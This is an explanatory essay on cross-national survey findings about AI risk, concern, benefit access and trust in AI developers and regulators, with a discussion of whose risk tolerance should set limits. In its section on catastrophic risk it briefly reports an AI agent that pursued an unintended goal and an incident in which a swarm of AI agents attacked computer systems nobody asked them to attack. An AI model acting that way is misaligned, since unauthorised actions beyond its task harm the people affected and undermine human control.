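# Cross-national differences in attitudes to AI risk, and whose tolerance should govern

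## One shared risk and many publics

People in different countries differ in how likely they consider a disaster from artificial intelligence (AI), how much the prospect worries them, whom they trust to prevent it, and how much danger they would accept in return for the technology's benefits. For many hazards, such differences do little harm because each country can follow its own preference. One can allow a food additive that its neighbour bans. But the gravest dangers of AI cross borders. An epidemic engineered with an AI system's help could start in one country and kill people in every other, so whoever decides how much of that risk to run also decides for people abroad.

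### What frontier AI is and who builds it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Unlike software that does one job, such as reading mammograms, a single frontier system can write computer code, answer medical questions and operate a computer on its user's behalf. Developers train these systems on enormous quantities of text, images and other data rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and they cannot fully predict that behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars, which partly explains why so few organisations build them.

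Most frontier AI developers are companies in the United States or China. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. Private firms accounted for 91% of the total. The United States also held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, compared with 15% for China and 10% for all other countries. "Notable" is a broader category than "frontier", so these counts probably make the number of frontier developers look larger than it is. The American firms include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the Chinese firms include DeepSeek and Alibaba.

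### The outcomes people fear

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control or extinction. The term excludes much of what people reasonably dislike about AI, such as fraud, lost jobs and biased decisions. Discussion of catastrophe centres on misuse and loss of control, though Bengio (2025) adds the concentration of power among actors that are already powerful in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*.

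Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, for example by making a biological weapon or attacking the computers that run a power grid. The fear is that AI will give expert knowledge to people who lack it. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers put extra safeguards on new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

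Loss of control covers scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. This would require systems that are able to undermine human control, tend to do so, and are used in a setting that gives them the opportunity. The tendency could arise unintentionally. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent (a system that acts by itself towards a goal) to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Training had produced a goal that the researchers did not intend, and they call a system with such a goal misaligned. The error was harmless in this experiment, but the same kind of error might be very serious in a system with access to critical infrastructure.

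Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some experts cited by Bengio and colleagues find human extinction plausible. Others think such outcomes are implausible because they expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired that assessment and co-chairs the UN panel, said in a United Nations press release (2026) that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grow, which leaves open how likely such harm is.

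Those closest to the technology take the danger seriously but rate the present risk as low. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's assessment of the risks from AI that does AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July 2026 models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He pointed to an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought a more capable swarm with similar misalignment could have caused catastrophic damage. Amodei has a commercial stake in the subject, and he acknowledges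 that critics have accused his company of hype and of seeking regulation that suits it.

### Two countries and one level of risk

Two imaginary countries, Arden and Belmar, have 100 million people each. Arden has companies that build frontier AI. Belmar has none, and its people pay for access to Arden's systems when they can afford it. If Arden's next generation of systems carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in both countries, a farmer in Belmar faces the same chance of dying from it as an engineer in Arden, and the expected number of deaths is 100,000 in each country.

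Belmar's parliament dislikes these odds and bans the systems. The ban may protect some jobs in Belmar's call centres, but the chance of catastrophe stays at 1 in 1,000 because the dangerous systems still run in Arden. It would fall only if losing Belmar's customers hurt Arden's companies enough to change how they built their products. The risk is shared, meaning that its level is the same for everyone and no country can choose a lower one for itself alone. Belmar can also benefit from this, because if Arden's companies pay for safeguards that halve the danger, people in Belmar become safer without paying anything.

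The two countries share the same chance of the event, but the damage could differ between them in any catastrophe short of extinction. The United Nations panel considers the global South disproportionately vulnerable to the misuse of AI because countries there have less capacity to withstand the harm.

The gains can differ far more. Suppose the new systems raise average income by $10,000 a year in Arden and by $500 in Belmar. Suppose also that people in both countries have the same tolerance for danger and would accept a 1-in-1,000 risk for no less than $5,000 a year. Voters in Arden will want to go ahead, and voters in Belmar will want to stop. A pollster would find a sharp national divide in support for AI and might attribute it to a cautious culture in Belmar, but the divide comes entirely from benefit access, the share of AI's gains that reaches a country's people.

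The incomes are invented, but diplomats describe something similar. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) carried an interview with Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired a UN meeting on AI governance in July 2026. He said that frontier developers are basically concentrated in the United States and China, and that developing countries worry about being left behind for good. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said in the United Nations press release that the benefits go to places that already have institutions, skills and data. Belmar might do better than its $500 if it had those things, so unequal gains are partly a matter of policy.

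Policy also affects the 1 in 1,000 figure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. He rejects the picture of AI development as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. If he is right, companies and officials in Arden in effect choose the number when they decide how long to test a system, what safeguards to fit and how fast to proceed. People in Belmar have no part in those decisions. Exposing people to a chance of harm without their agreement is called risk imposition, and Arden's own citizens may face it too if nobody has asked them.

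### Five things that are easy to confuse

People within a single country disagree too, and a phrase such as "public fear of AI" can cover several quite different disagreements.

Perceived probability is how likely a person believes a harm to be. Risk perception combines that belief with a belief about how bad the harm would be. Concern is the worry a person reports in a survey, and it need not match perceived probability. Many people dread flying but drive to the airport without worrying, even though they know that flying is safer.

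Risk attitude is how much weight a person gives to the bad outcomes of a gamble whose odds are agreed. Suppose two people are offered a coin toss that pays $100 for heads and nothing for tails. One would rather have a certain $30, while the other would not sell the chance for less than $50. They agree on the odds, but the first gives more weight to the possibility of ending up with nothing.

Risk tolerance is the highest probability of a stated harm that a person or population would accept for a stated benefit. A question about risk tolerance has to specify both the harm and the benefit, since someone might accept a 1% chance of disaster for a cure for cancer but no chance for a better search engine. Trust is willingness to rely on a developer or regulator whose conduct one cannot check.

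Ines and Tomas are neighbours in Arden. Ines, who has a fatal disease, thinks an AI catastrophe is fairly likely but would accept the risk for a cure. That is a reasonable hope if Amodei is right that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Tomas, who is healthy, thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely but would not accept the risk for any benefit.

| | A question that would bring it out | Ines | Tomas |
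|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived probability | How likely is an AI catastrophe in your lifetime? | 20% | 0.01% |
| Concern | How much does it worry you? | Little; her illness worries her more | A great deal |
| Risk attitude | When everyone agrees on the odds, how heavily do you weigh the worst outcome? | In proportion to its probability | Far beyond its probability |
| Risk tolerance | What is the highest chance of catastrophe you would accept for a cure for most major diseases? | 25% | Zero |
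| Trust | Would you rely on the developers' word about safety? | No | Yes |

A pollster who asked only about likelihood would record Ines as the alarmed neighbour, while one who asked only about worry would pick Tomas. To find out what each would permit, the pollster has to compare the probability each perceives with the probability each would tolerate. Ines would let development continue because she puts the risk at 20% and would tolerate 25%, whereas Tomas would stop it because he puts the risk at 0.01% and would tolerate none. Asking about worry can't replace this comparison, since people can be frightened of surgery and still consent to it.

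Tomas's zero need not come from his attitude to risk, either. He might believe that no cure can be weighed against the end of humanity, however small the chance. Or he might object to a company taking that chance with other people's lives, but feel differently if everyone had agreed to it. A survey that records only the zero cannot distinguish these positions, although they call for different responses.

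Trust affects attitudes to AI risk mainly by changing how likely people think harm is. Few people can inspect a frontier system, so most estimates of its danger depend on someone else's word. Governments are often in the same position. The United Nations panel found that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. Even professional evaluators have worked within limits set by the developer. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. Ines, who does not take developers at their word, could see a reassuring assessment and keep her estimate at 20%, while Tomas could believe the assessment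 completely and still say no.

The same distinctions apply to a word like "low". Someone who calls a risk low is estimating it and usually also suggesting that the estimate is small enough to accept. If one person would accept a chance of one in a thousand and another only one in a million, they can disagree about whether the same figure is low without either being mistaken.

### What populations differ about, and whose view should fix the limit

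Survey researchers can help identify what populations disagree about, which affects what anyone could do about it. If people in Arden and Belmar disagree about how likely harm is, better evidence might bring them closer. If the problem is distrust, inspections might help. If Belmar objects to carrying a risk for Arden's profit, a fairer division of the gains might help. A difference in tolerance that remained after all that would be harder to deal with, because each side could be fully informed and still want a different level of risk.

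Whose view should set the risk limit is a question of ethics and politics. A risk limit is the highest level of risk that a rule, treaty or company policy allows. Calls for limits of various kinds are now common. TechCentral's *UN warns AI could disrupt democracy itself* (2026) reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants agreed red lines for AI, which he says could pose an existential risk to humanity. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Even with such a cap on capability, someone would still have to judge how much danger remained and whether it was acceptable.

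Surveys cannot settle that, because the result depends on the decision rule, the procedure that turns many tolerances into one risk limit. A third neighbour might accept a 1% chance of catastrophe for the same cures. If everyone must consent, the limit is zero, because Tomas accepts no risk. The same three answers give a limit of 1% if the rule is to take the median, and almost 9% if it is to take the average, mostly because of Ines. All of these calculations leave out the people of Belmar. At present, developers themselves set many of the thresholds that restrict frontier models, and the United Nations panel notes that these thresholds have no standard evaluation or outside verification.

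## How worried and how hopeful people are, country by country

The largest recent surveys of opinion about AI come from the American Pew Research Center, the polling companies Gallup and Ipsos, and the British research firm Public First. They asked mostly about things people might notice in their own lives, such as jobs and everyday products. The answers show how worried and hopeful people are, but not how much risk they would accept.

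People in rich countries generally report more worry than people in poorer ones. But South Korea and Brazil each rank near the top on one question and near the bottom on another.

### Concern about AI in daily life

Pew's latest survey covers 37 countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes a mixture of concern and excitement, and pessimism about jobs and inequality. Interviewers questioned more than 50,000 people between February and June 2026, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). That averages about 1,350 people per country, which gives a margin of error of around three percentage points for a single country, so small differences between countries may be due to sampling error.

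Pew Research Center interviewed people by telephone, face to face and online for its spring international survey, generally using national samples (*Methodology*, 2026). The mix helps in poorer countries, where an online-only poll would miss people who rarely or never use the internet.

Pew asks people whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. In the American version (Pew Research Center, 2026), Pew varies the order of the first two answers so that neither gains from always coming first.

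This question compares two feelings without measuring the strength of either. Someone who finds chatbots useless and mildly annoying could choose "more concerned than excited", and so could someone who expects AI to kill everyone. Ines, the sick woman in Arden who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, might choose "more excited than concerned" because she hopes for a cure.

TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) reported that across the 37 countries, a median of 37% were more concerned than excited and a median of 41% felt both equally. Each median is the middle figure when the countries are ranked from lowest to highest. Each country counts once, so Israel, with about 10 million people, has the same weight as India, with more than 1.4 billion. The median therefore describes a typical country and may differ a good deal from the percentage for the 37 countries'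 combined population.

The share of people more concerned than excited was highest in Australia (53%), the United States and Brazil (both 52%) and Canada (50%), according to АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a Russian news agency's summary of the results. Pew Research Center published the full breakdown for the United States, where another 37% were equally concerned and excited and only 9% were mainly excited.

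TechSpot names Israel as the only country where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned, but АПН lists five: Israel (29% mainly excited), Ghana (27%), Nigeria (25%), South Korea (21%) and Bangladesh (10%). Perhaps the lead in the other four was too small to be statistically reliable, which would reconcile the two accounts. Even a reliable lead in Bangladesh would not show much enthusiasm, because if only 10% were mainly excited and even fewer were mainly concerned, at least 80% felt both equally or gave no answer.

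### What changed after 2025

A year earlier, Pew had asked people in 25 countries the same question. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reported that a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. About half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were mainly concerned. The largest group was equally concerned and excited in 15 countries and mainly excited in none. The share mainly concerned was lowest in South Korea (16%) and India (19%), according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

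The median for concern rose from 34% to 37%, but the two medians cover different sets of countries. For example, if concern is 20%, 30% and 40% in three countries, the median is 30%. Adding two countries at 45% and 50% raises the median to 40%, even if nobody has changed their mind.

Figures for a single country avoid this problem. In the United States, the share who were mainly concerned went from 50% in June 2025 to 52% in June 2026. Both surveys had a margin of error, 1.8 points in the later one, so the two-point rise could easily be chance. Lippert describes growing concern in "some places" rather than worldwide. Where concern has grown in recent years, young people account for the increase, and АПН singles out Poland, Sweden, Brazil, Japan and Australia.

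Even so, older people remain more likely to be concerned, sometimes by a wide margin. In Greece in 2025, 59% of adults aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of those aged 18 to 34. Young Greeks were closer to the South Korean average than to older Greeks. The 41-point gap between the two Greek age groups is larger than the 34-point gap between the most and least concerned countries in the survey.

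Poushter and colleagues found smaller divides elsewhere. In Britain, 47% of women and 32% of men were mainly concerned, which implies about 40% overall. In about half the countries, people with less education were more likely to be concerned. Some of these comparisons are a little uncertain because, in several countries, older and less educated people were less likely to answer the question.

Pew Research Center (2025) took some of its answers for the United States from a separate survey. It left the country out of parts of the analysis because it could not directly compare the two samples.

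### Jobs and the gap between rich and poor

People are much gloomier about AI's effect on jobs. Pew asked whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. "Fewer jobs" was the most common answer in 34 of the 37 countries. TechSpot reports medians of 46% for fewer jobs, 13% for not much difference, 9% for more jobs and 25% for not sure.

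South Korea and Australia were the most pessimistic, with 76% in each expecting fewer jobs, followed by the United States at 71%. АПН also reports 68% in Greece, 61% in both Canada and Britain, and 60% in France.

At the other extreme, 26% of Nigerians expected fewer jobs and 27% expected more. Nearly half gave neither answer, so the low figure does not show confidence. In Thailand and the Philippines, the most common answer was "not sure". In many middle-income countries, wealthier and better educated people were more likely to predict job losses, largely because poorer and less educated people were more often uncertain. Rich and poor countries may therefore differ on this question partly because fewer people in poor countries have formed a view.

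The United States is the only country where Pew had asked the question before. The share of Americans expecting fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, while the share expecting more stayed at 5% (Pew Research Center, 2026). The share expecting little difference fell by four points, and the share who were unsure fell by two.

In all 37 countries Pew surveyed, more people expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor than to narrow it. The share who expected a wider gap was 54% in South Korea, 52% in Australia, 46% in the United States, 42% in Greece and 41% in Canada, according to АПН. In most countries, no more than 10% expected a narrower gap. Pakistan had the highest share, at 24%.

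Only 16% of South Koreans were mainly concerned about AI in daily life in 2025, yet a year later they led the world in expecting AI to destroy jobs and increase inequality. Their mood may have darkened between the two surveys, but probably not by enough to explain this, since 21% were still mainly excited in 2026, more than double the American share. People can expect a technology to put many people out of work and still look forward to using it. They might believe that their own jobs are safe, or think that the gains are worth the losses. South Korea shows that an entire population can combine high risk perception with low concern.

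Age also affects answers to the two questions differently. Older people are more likely to be concerned about AI in daily life, but in several countries, including Canada, France, Sweden, India and Indonesia, people aged 18 to 34 were more likely than their elders to expect job losses. Young people have most of their working lives ahead of them, so a 20-year forecast about jobs matters more to them than to people close to retirement.

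Knowing more about AI goes along with both excitement and pessimism. In the 2025 survey, 39% of South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. In 2026, Pew's Moira Fagan told reporters that people who were more aware of AI were more likely to expect it to eliminate jobs, according to The News International. Teaching people about AI would not necessarily make them calmer or more frightened overall.

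### Hope for better lives

Gallup published more positive results five days after Pew. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) found that optimism outweighed concern across 37 countries, though people in Western countries reported high levels of worry. In 34 of the 37, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*).

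Pew found that mainly concerned people outnumber mainly excited ones almost everywhere, but it asked a different question from Gallup, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Gallup's count of countries also does not show the size of each lead. A country where 41% feel positive and 40% feel negative counts the same as one where the split is 80% to 10%.

Gallup also asked people what they expected from AI. In 25 of the countries, a majority of adults aware of AI said it would improve their daily lives, and in 18 a majority expected it to benefit their country. Chalfant's figure of 25 countries covers only people who know about AI, which matters most where awareness is low. If half of a country's adults had heard of AI and 60% of them expected to benefit, the country would count as having a hopeful majority, although they would be only 30% of all adults.

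There are seven more countries where people expect AI to benefit them personally than where they expect it to benefit their country. This difference is hard to interpret without knowing which countries they are, but it suggests that some people think AI will be good for them and less good for those around them. South Koreans' combination of excitement about AI and pessimism about jobs would fit this pattern.

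Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, the fifth edition of an annual survey, was published in June 2026 and covers 32 countries. It lets people express both hope and fear about AI. Almost equal numbers said that AI makes them excited and that it makes them nervous, and many said both. Pew also found a large group of people who are equally concerned and excited. Mixed feelings about AI are common, so dividing a country into optimists and pessimists leaves out many of its people.

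The regional averages in the Ipsos survey differ more clearly. People in Asia and Latin America were more likely to think AI has more benefits than drawbacks and to be excited about products and services that use it, while people in Europe and North America were more likely to be nervous. These attitudes have changed little since a sudden shift between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT brought AI chatbots to a mass audience. AI systems have improved greatly since then, so either most people have not noticed or the improvement has not changed how they feel.

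On average, 54% of people in the 32 countries said that AI products had already changed their lives in the past three to five years, and 66% expected a greater impact in the next three to five. People's hopes for AI partly reflect how much they have benefited so far, and some of the benefits are unevenly spread. Overall, 62% of workers said that AI had saved them time at work in the past year, including 70% of those with higher incomes, 60% of those in middle-income households and 54% of those in low-income households.

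### Whether AI will make society better

Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, about 1,200 per country on average, on the broader question of whether AI would make society better or worse. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* summarises the results as net views, the share giving one answer minus the share giving the opposite one. If 30% of people in a country expected AI to make society better and 50% expected it to make society worse, the net view would be minus 20 points.

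The United States and Canada had the most negative net views, followed by France, Britain and Germany. Nigeria had the most positive, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil.

Just over a third of all respondents placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. That put it ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between powerful countries, issues that have dominated politics for years. Naming AI as a top concern is a higher bar than calling it worrying, because respondents have to weigh it against their other concerns.

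### Rich countries, poorer countries and the exceptions

The table compares nine countries on the Pew and Public First questions. Poushter and colleagues, Axios, TechSpot and АПН reported the Pew figures, and Zhang and Johnson reported the Public First rankings.

| Country | More concerned than excited, 2025 (Pew) | More concerned than excited, 2026 (Pew) | Expect fewer jobs, 2026 (Pew) | Net view of AI's effect on society (Public First, 15 countries) |
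|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | About half | 53% | 76% | Not surveyed |
| United States | 50% | 52% | 71% | One of the two most negative |
| Canada | — | 50% | 61% | One of the two most negative |
| Britain | About 40% | — | 61% | Fourth most negative |
| Greece | About half | — | 68% | Not surveyed |
| South Korea | 16% | — | 76% | Not surveyed |
| Brazil | About half | 52% | — | Fourth most positive |
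| India | 19% | — | — | Third most positive |
| Nigeria | — | — | 26% | Most positive |

Income explains much of the order. Pew found concern especially widespread in high-income countries, where people were also more likely to expect AI to widen inequality. Public First's results fit the pattern almost perfectly at both extremes, with five rich countries at the gloomy end and four developing countries at the hopeful end. Gallup and Ipsos both report more worry in the West. The four organisations asked different questions and found roughly the same thing, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one questionnaire.

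People in richer countries tend to be more concerned about AI in daily life, but there are large exceptions. Israel is rich, yet it is the only country that both accounts of Pew's 2026 results describe as more excited than concerned. South Korea is also rich, and it was the least concerned country in 2025. Wealth alone therefore doesn't explain the concern. On jobs, though, South Korea clearly fits the rich-country pattern.

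Brazil also breaks the pattern, because it is a middle-income country where Pew found concern about AI in daily life to be as common as in the United States. Yet the two countries are near opposite ends of the range on Public First's question about what AI will do for society, with Brazil among the most positive. Brazilians' concern also fits poorly with the Ipsos finding that Latin Americans tend to be excited about AI products, although one country can easily differ from a regional average.

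Brazilians might expect AI to help their country grow while disliking its arrival in their phones, schools and workplaces, though the surveys cannot confirm this. Whether Brazil counts as worried or hopeful depends on the survey question. Anyone who wanted to give worried countries more influence over AI would therefore have to choose a question, and Brazil would be grouped with the United States or with Nigeria depending on that choice.

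People in English-speaking countries also tend to be more worried than those in other rich countries, though this pattern is less consistent. Australia, the United States and Canada were among the four most concerned countries in 2026. But in 2025 Italy was as concerned as the United States, and Greece was close behind.

### Loss of control and extinction

None of the figures in the table measures fear of catastrophe. Australia's 53% may include people who expect human extinction, but it also includes people worried about fraud, their children's schoolwork or losing a job. Since 76% of Australians expect AI to reduce employment, many would be concerned even if they had never heard of dangerous superintelligence. Pew asked about daily life, so we can't tell whether the 19% of Indians who were mainly concerned in 2025 think a catastrophe more or less likely than Australians do.

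Loss of human control over advanced AI systems was among the most common concerns in the 15 countries Public First surveyed, along with job losses and misuse by bad actors. Zhang and Johnson report that many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control" as a major source of anxiety.

This is useful evidence that fear of losing control of AI extends beyond AI researchers, and it probably extends beyond Americans and Britons too. If Public First interviewed similar numbers of people in each country, those two countries supplied only about 13% of the sample, so their answers alone would be unlikely to make loss of control one of the most common concerns. But the combined result for all 15 countries doesn't show whether the fear is as common in Nigeria or Vietnam as it is in Canada.

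It is also unclear what people meant. An AI that "takes control" could be overriding a driver, running a company without human managers, or seizing power over the world, and only the last is clearly catastrophic. "Misuse by bad actors" is just as broad, since it covers both a faked voice on the phone and an engineered epidemic. A person can also name a scenario as a major worry while thinking it very unlikely, as Tomas does.

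Pollsters have asked about human extinction from AI mainly in the United States and Britain. For most other countries, there is far more data on whether people expect AI to take their jobs than on whether they expect it to cause extinction. Public First's 15-country survey did not include China, a particularly important gap in its evidence on loss of control because China is one of the two main countries developing frontier AI.

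The debate has also changed since Pew finished its interviews in June 2026. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke in favour of slowing AI development, and The News International linked the timing of Pew's report to similar calls from AI company leaders. People who thought of AI mainly as a threat to jobs in the spring may have heard much more about catastrophe by the autumn. Pew's 2026 figures cannot show whether that affected their views.

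## Trust in AI developers and in those who regulate them

How dangerous people think frontier AI is depends partly on whether they trust the companies that build it and the officials who oversee those companies. This trust also varies widely between countries. In India, 89% of adults trust their country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 22% in Greece.

### Competence, motives and trustworthiness

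People who rely on a developer but cannot check its conduct need to trust both its competence and its motives. They need to believe that its engineers can find a dangerous flaw before release and that its managers would delay a profitable product to fix it. Hiring better engineers might reassure someone who doubts the company's competence, but not someone who suspects that its managers would overrule the engineers.

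A developer is trustworthy if it has the competence and motives that people assume when they trust it. Polls measure only how much people trust it, which can be too much or too little. If the leading company in Arden quietly disbanded its safety team, it would immediately become less trustworthy, but its poll ratings would not change until the news got out.

People can also trust an AI product while distrusting the company that makes it. A woman in Belmar might use a chatbot from Arden to translate letters from her bank. She has done this hundreds of times, she can usually tell when a translation makes no sense, and a mistake wastes an afternoon at most. Her experience is good evidence about the chatbot's translations, but not about whether the company would hold back a system that could help someone make a biological weapon, because she has never seen the company face that choice.

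Many Americans seem to use AI chatbots while distrusting AI companies. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reported on a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults, in which 49% used chatbots, 59% distrusted AI companies and 67% distrusted the government to regulate AI. Even if every non-user distrusted the companies, 8% of adults would be users who distrust them. The true share is probably much higher, since non-users are unlikely to be unanimous.

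Weaker evidence suggests the same split in other countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data on AI from a Stanford University institute, includes results from an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025. In the survey, 55% trusted AI not to discriminate against any group, while 48% trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data. The gap is small, and it may only mean that people worry more about data protection than about bias, which is a different problem.

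### Trust in AI companies

The average for Ipsos' question about personal data has barely changed, at 47% in both 2024 and 2026, though the set of countries varied. Britain was well below average in 2026, at 37%, and Ipsos' *The British reserve* describes a "trust deficit" there. Only 38% of Britons trusted AI not to discriminate, so they seem to be about as doubtful of AI itself as of the companies.

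The Ipsos question covers any company that uses AI, including supermarkets and banks. A respondent could trust all of them with personal data and still doubt that a frontier developer would delay a dangerous model.

The University of Melbourne and KPMG asked 48,340 people in 47 countries a more relevant question, how confident they were in industry to develop and use AI in the public interest. That question covers industry's motives as well as its competence. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that people in emerging economies were more confident in industry than people in advanced ones, and more likely to consider existing regulation and safeguards adequate. The pattern was strongest in China, India, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

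These differences remained after the researchers controlled for age and education, but the survey was online. According to Stanford HAI, its Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general. Statistical controls can correct for the excess of graduates, but not for the exclusion of people without internet access, who may have had little contact with AI or its makers.

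In the same survey, employees reported whether they rely on AI's output when making decisions and whether they are comfortable giving it the information it needs. Overall, 53% trusted AI at work, compared with 40% to 48% in most North American and European countries. Questions about reliance fit the definition of trust better than questions about feelings, but employees may rely on a tool because their manager expects them to.

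Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* compares trust in AI companies with trust in other institutions, but it does so only in the United States, and Morning Consult sells this kind of data. Americans' net trust in themselves to use AI responsibly was plus 16, compared with minus 14 for AI companies, minus 18 for large technology companies and minus 23 for social media. The difference between AI companies and large technology companies may not mean much, since Google is both.

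Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reports that surveys in Europe and the United States found distrust of both AI and the executives who promote it. Better products would do little to change the minds of people who object to the executives' motives.

### Trust in one's own government

People in many countries trust governments somewhat more than companies on AI. Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* reports that, across the 25 countries in its 2025 survey, a median of 55% of adults had at least some trust in their country to regulate AI effectively, while 32% did not. In India, 71% had "a lot" of trust.

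In the same spring, Ipsos asked whether people trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. The average was 54%, almost identical to Pew's median, but the two surveys' results for the same country are often far apart. The Ipsos figures in the table come from Stanford HAI.

| Country | Trust their country to regulate AI effectively (Pew, 2025) | Trust their government to regulate AI responsibly (Ipsos, 2025) |
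|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 65% |
| Indonesia | About two-thirds or more | 76% |
| South Africa | About two-thirds or more | 55% |
| Germany | About two-thirds or more | 49% |
| Netherlands | About two-thirds or more | 48% |
| Australia | About two-thirds or more | 46% |
| United States | 44% | 31% |
| Greece | 22% | Not surveyed |
| Singapore | Not surveyed | 81% |

The samples and the wording may each explain some of the difference. "Government" may bring to mind the politicians in office, while "country" can include courts and civil servants. "Effectively" is mainly about competence, and "responsibly" is closer to motives. An Australian who thinks officials could control AI but suspects they will give in to lobbyists might say yes to Pew and no to Ipsos.

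The United States came last in the Ipsos ranking, but Ipsos did not survey Greece, where Pew found trust at half the American level.

Trust in a country's regulation also depends on who is in power. In most of the countries Pew surveyed, supporters of the governing party were more trusting than other people. In the United States, which had a Republican president at the time, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted their country to regulate AI, counting people who lean toward each party. A change of president might reverse those figures without any change in the regulators' abilities.

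Most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models, so some of the trust in governments' competence is probably misplaced. But people may be thinking of more ordinary regulation, such as rules on facial recognition, which their government may well be able to enforce.

Governments also use AI themselves, and people who trust them to regulate others may not welcome that. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector*, from the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, found that most people are sceptical about AI in public services. In its 2025 survey, the OECD asked separately whether agencies would use AI to tailor services better and whether they would protect personal information from misuse, so the results can distinguish doubts about usefulness from doubts about safety.

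### Trust in the United States, China and the European Union

For protection from a disaster that would cross borders, people in most countries depend on rules that the United States and China set for their own companies. They also depend, though less, on the European Union, which can set conditions for selling AI in its large market.

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* found in 2025 that more people trusted their own country and the EU to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China. A separate chapter, *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, reports that across 25 countries a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively and 34% did not, compared with 37% and 48% for the United States and 27% and 60% for China. The EU was the most trusted of the three, although it has the least direct control over frontier developers. Its lead did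 not depend on Europeans favouring their own institutions, since median trust in it was still 48% in the countries outside the EU.

Trust varied widely around these medians. At least six in ten adults in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya trusted the United States, while most European publics broadly distrusted it. Americans were about as likely to trust the EU (43%) as their own country (44%). In Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, more people trusted China than distrusted it, but only 13% of Americans and 7% of Japanese trusted it.

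Much of this trust or distrust seems to be about foreign policy rather than AI. Among Turks with a favourable view of the United States, 57% trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. The equivalent figures for China were 55% and 21%. In Australia, 53% of people on the political right trusted the United States, compared with 15% on the left. Few people in either country are likely to have studied American AI law, so most are probably judging the United States as a whole.

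The News International reported that in Pew's 2026 results for seven middle-income countries, a median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU. China was the most trusted of the three in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, and among Palestinians in the West Bank and East Jerusalem.

The medians for trust in China, 27% in the 2025 survey and 43% a year later, don't show that trust rose, because they describe different populations. None of these five places was among the 25 countries in the 2025 survey. The newer median also doesn't cover all 37 countries in the 2026 survey. *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), published by CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, reports it for 12 countries and regions.

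*People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Miner, 2026) reports that views of China have recently become more favourable and views of the United States less so. Most of the publics Pew surveyed now prefer China to the United States. Pew's Moira Fagan thinks this probably contributes to trust in China on AI.

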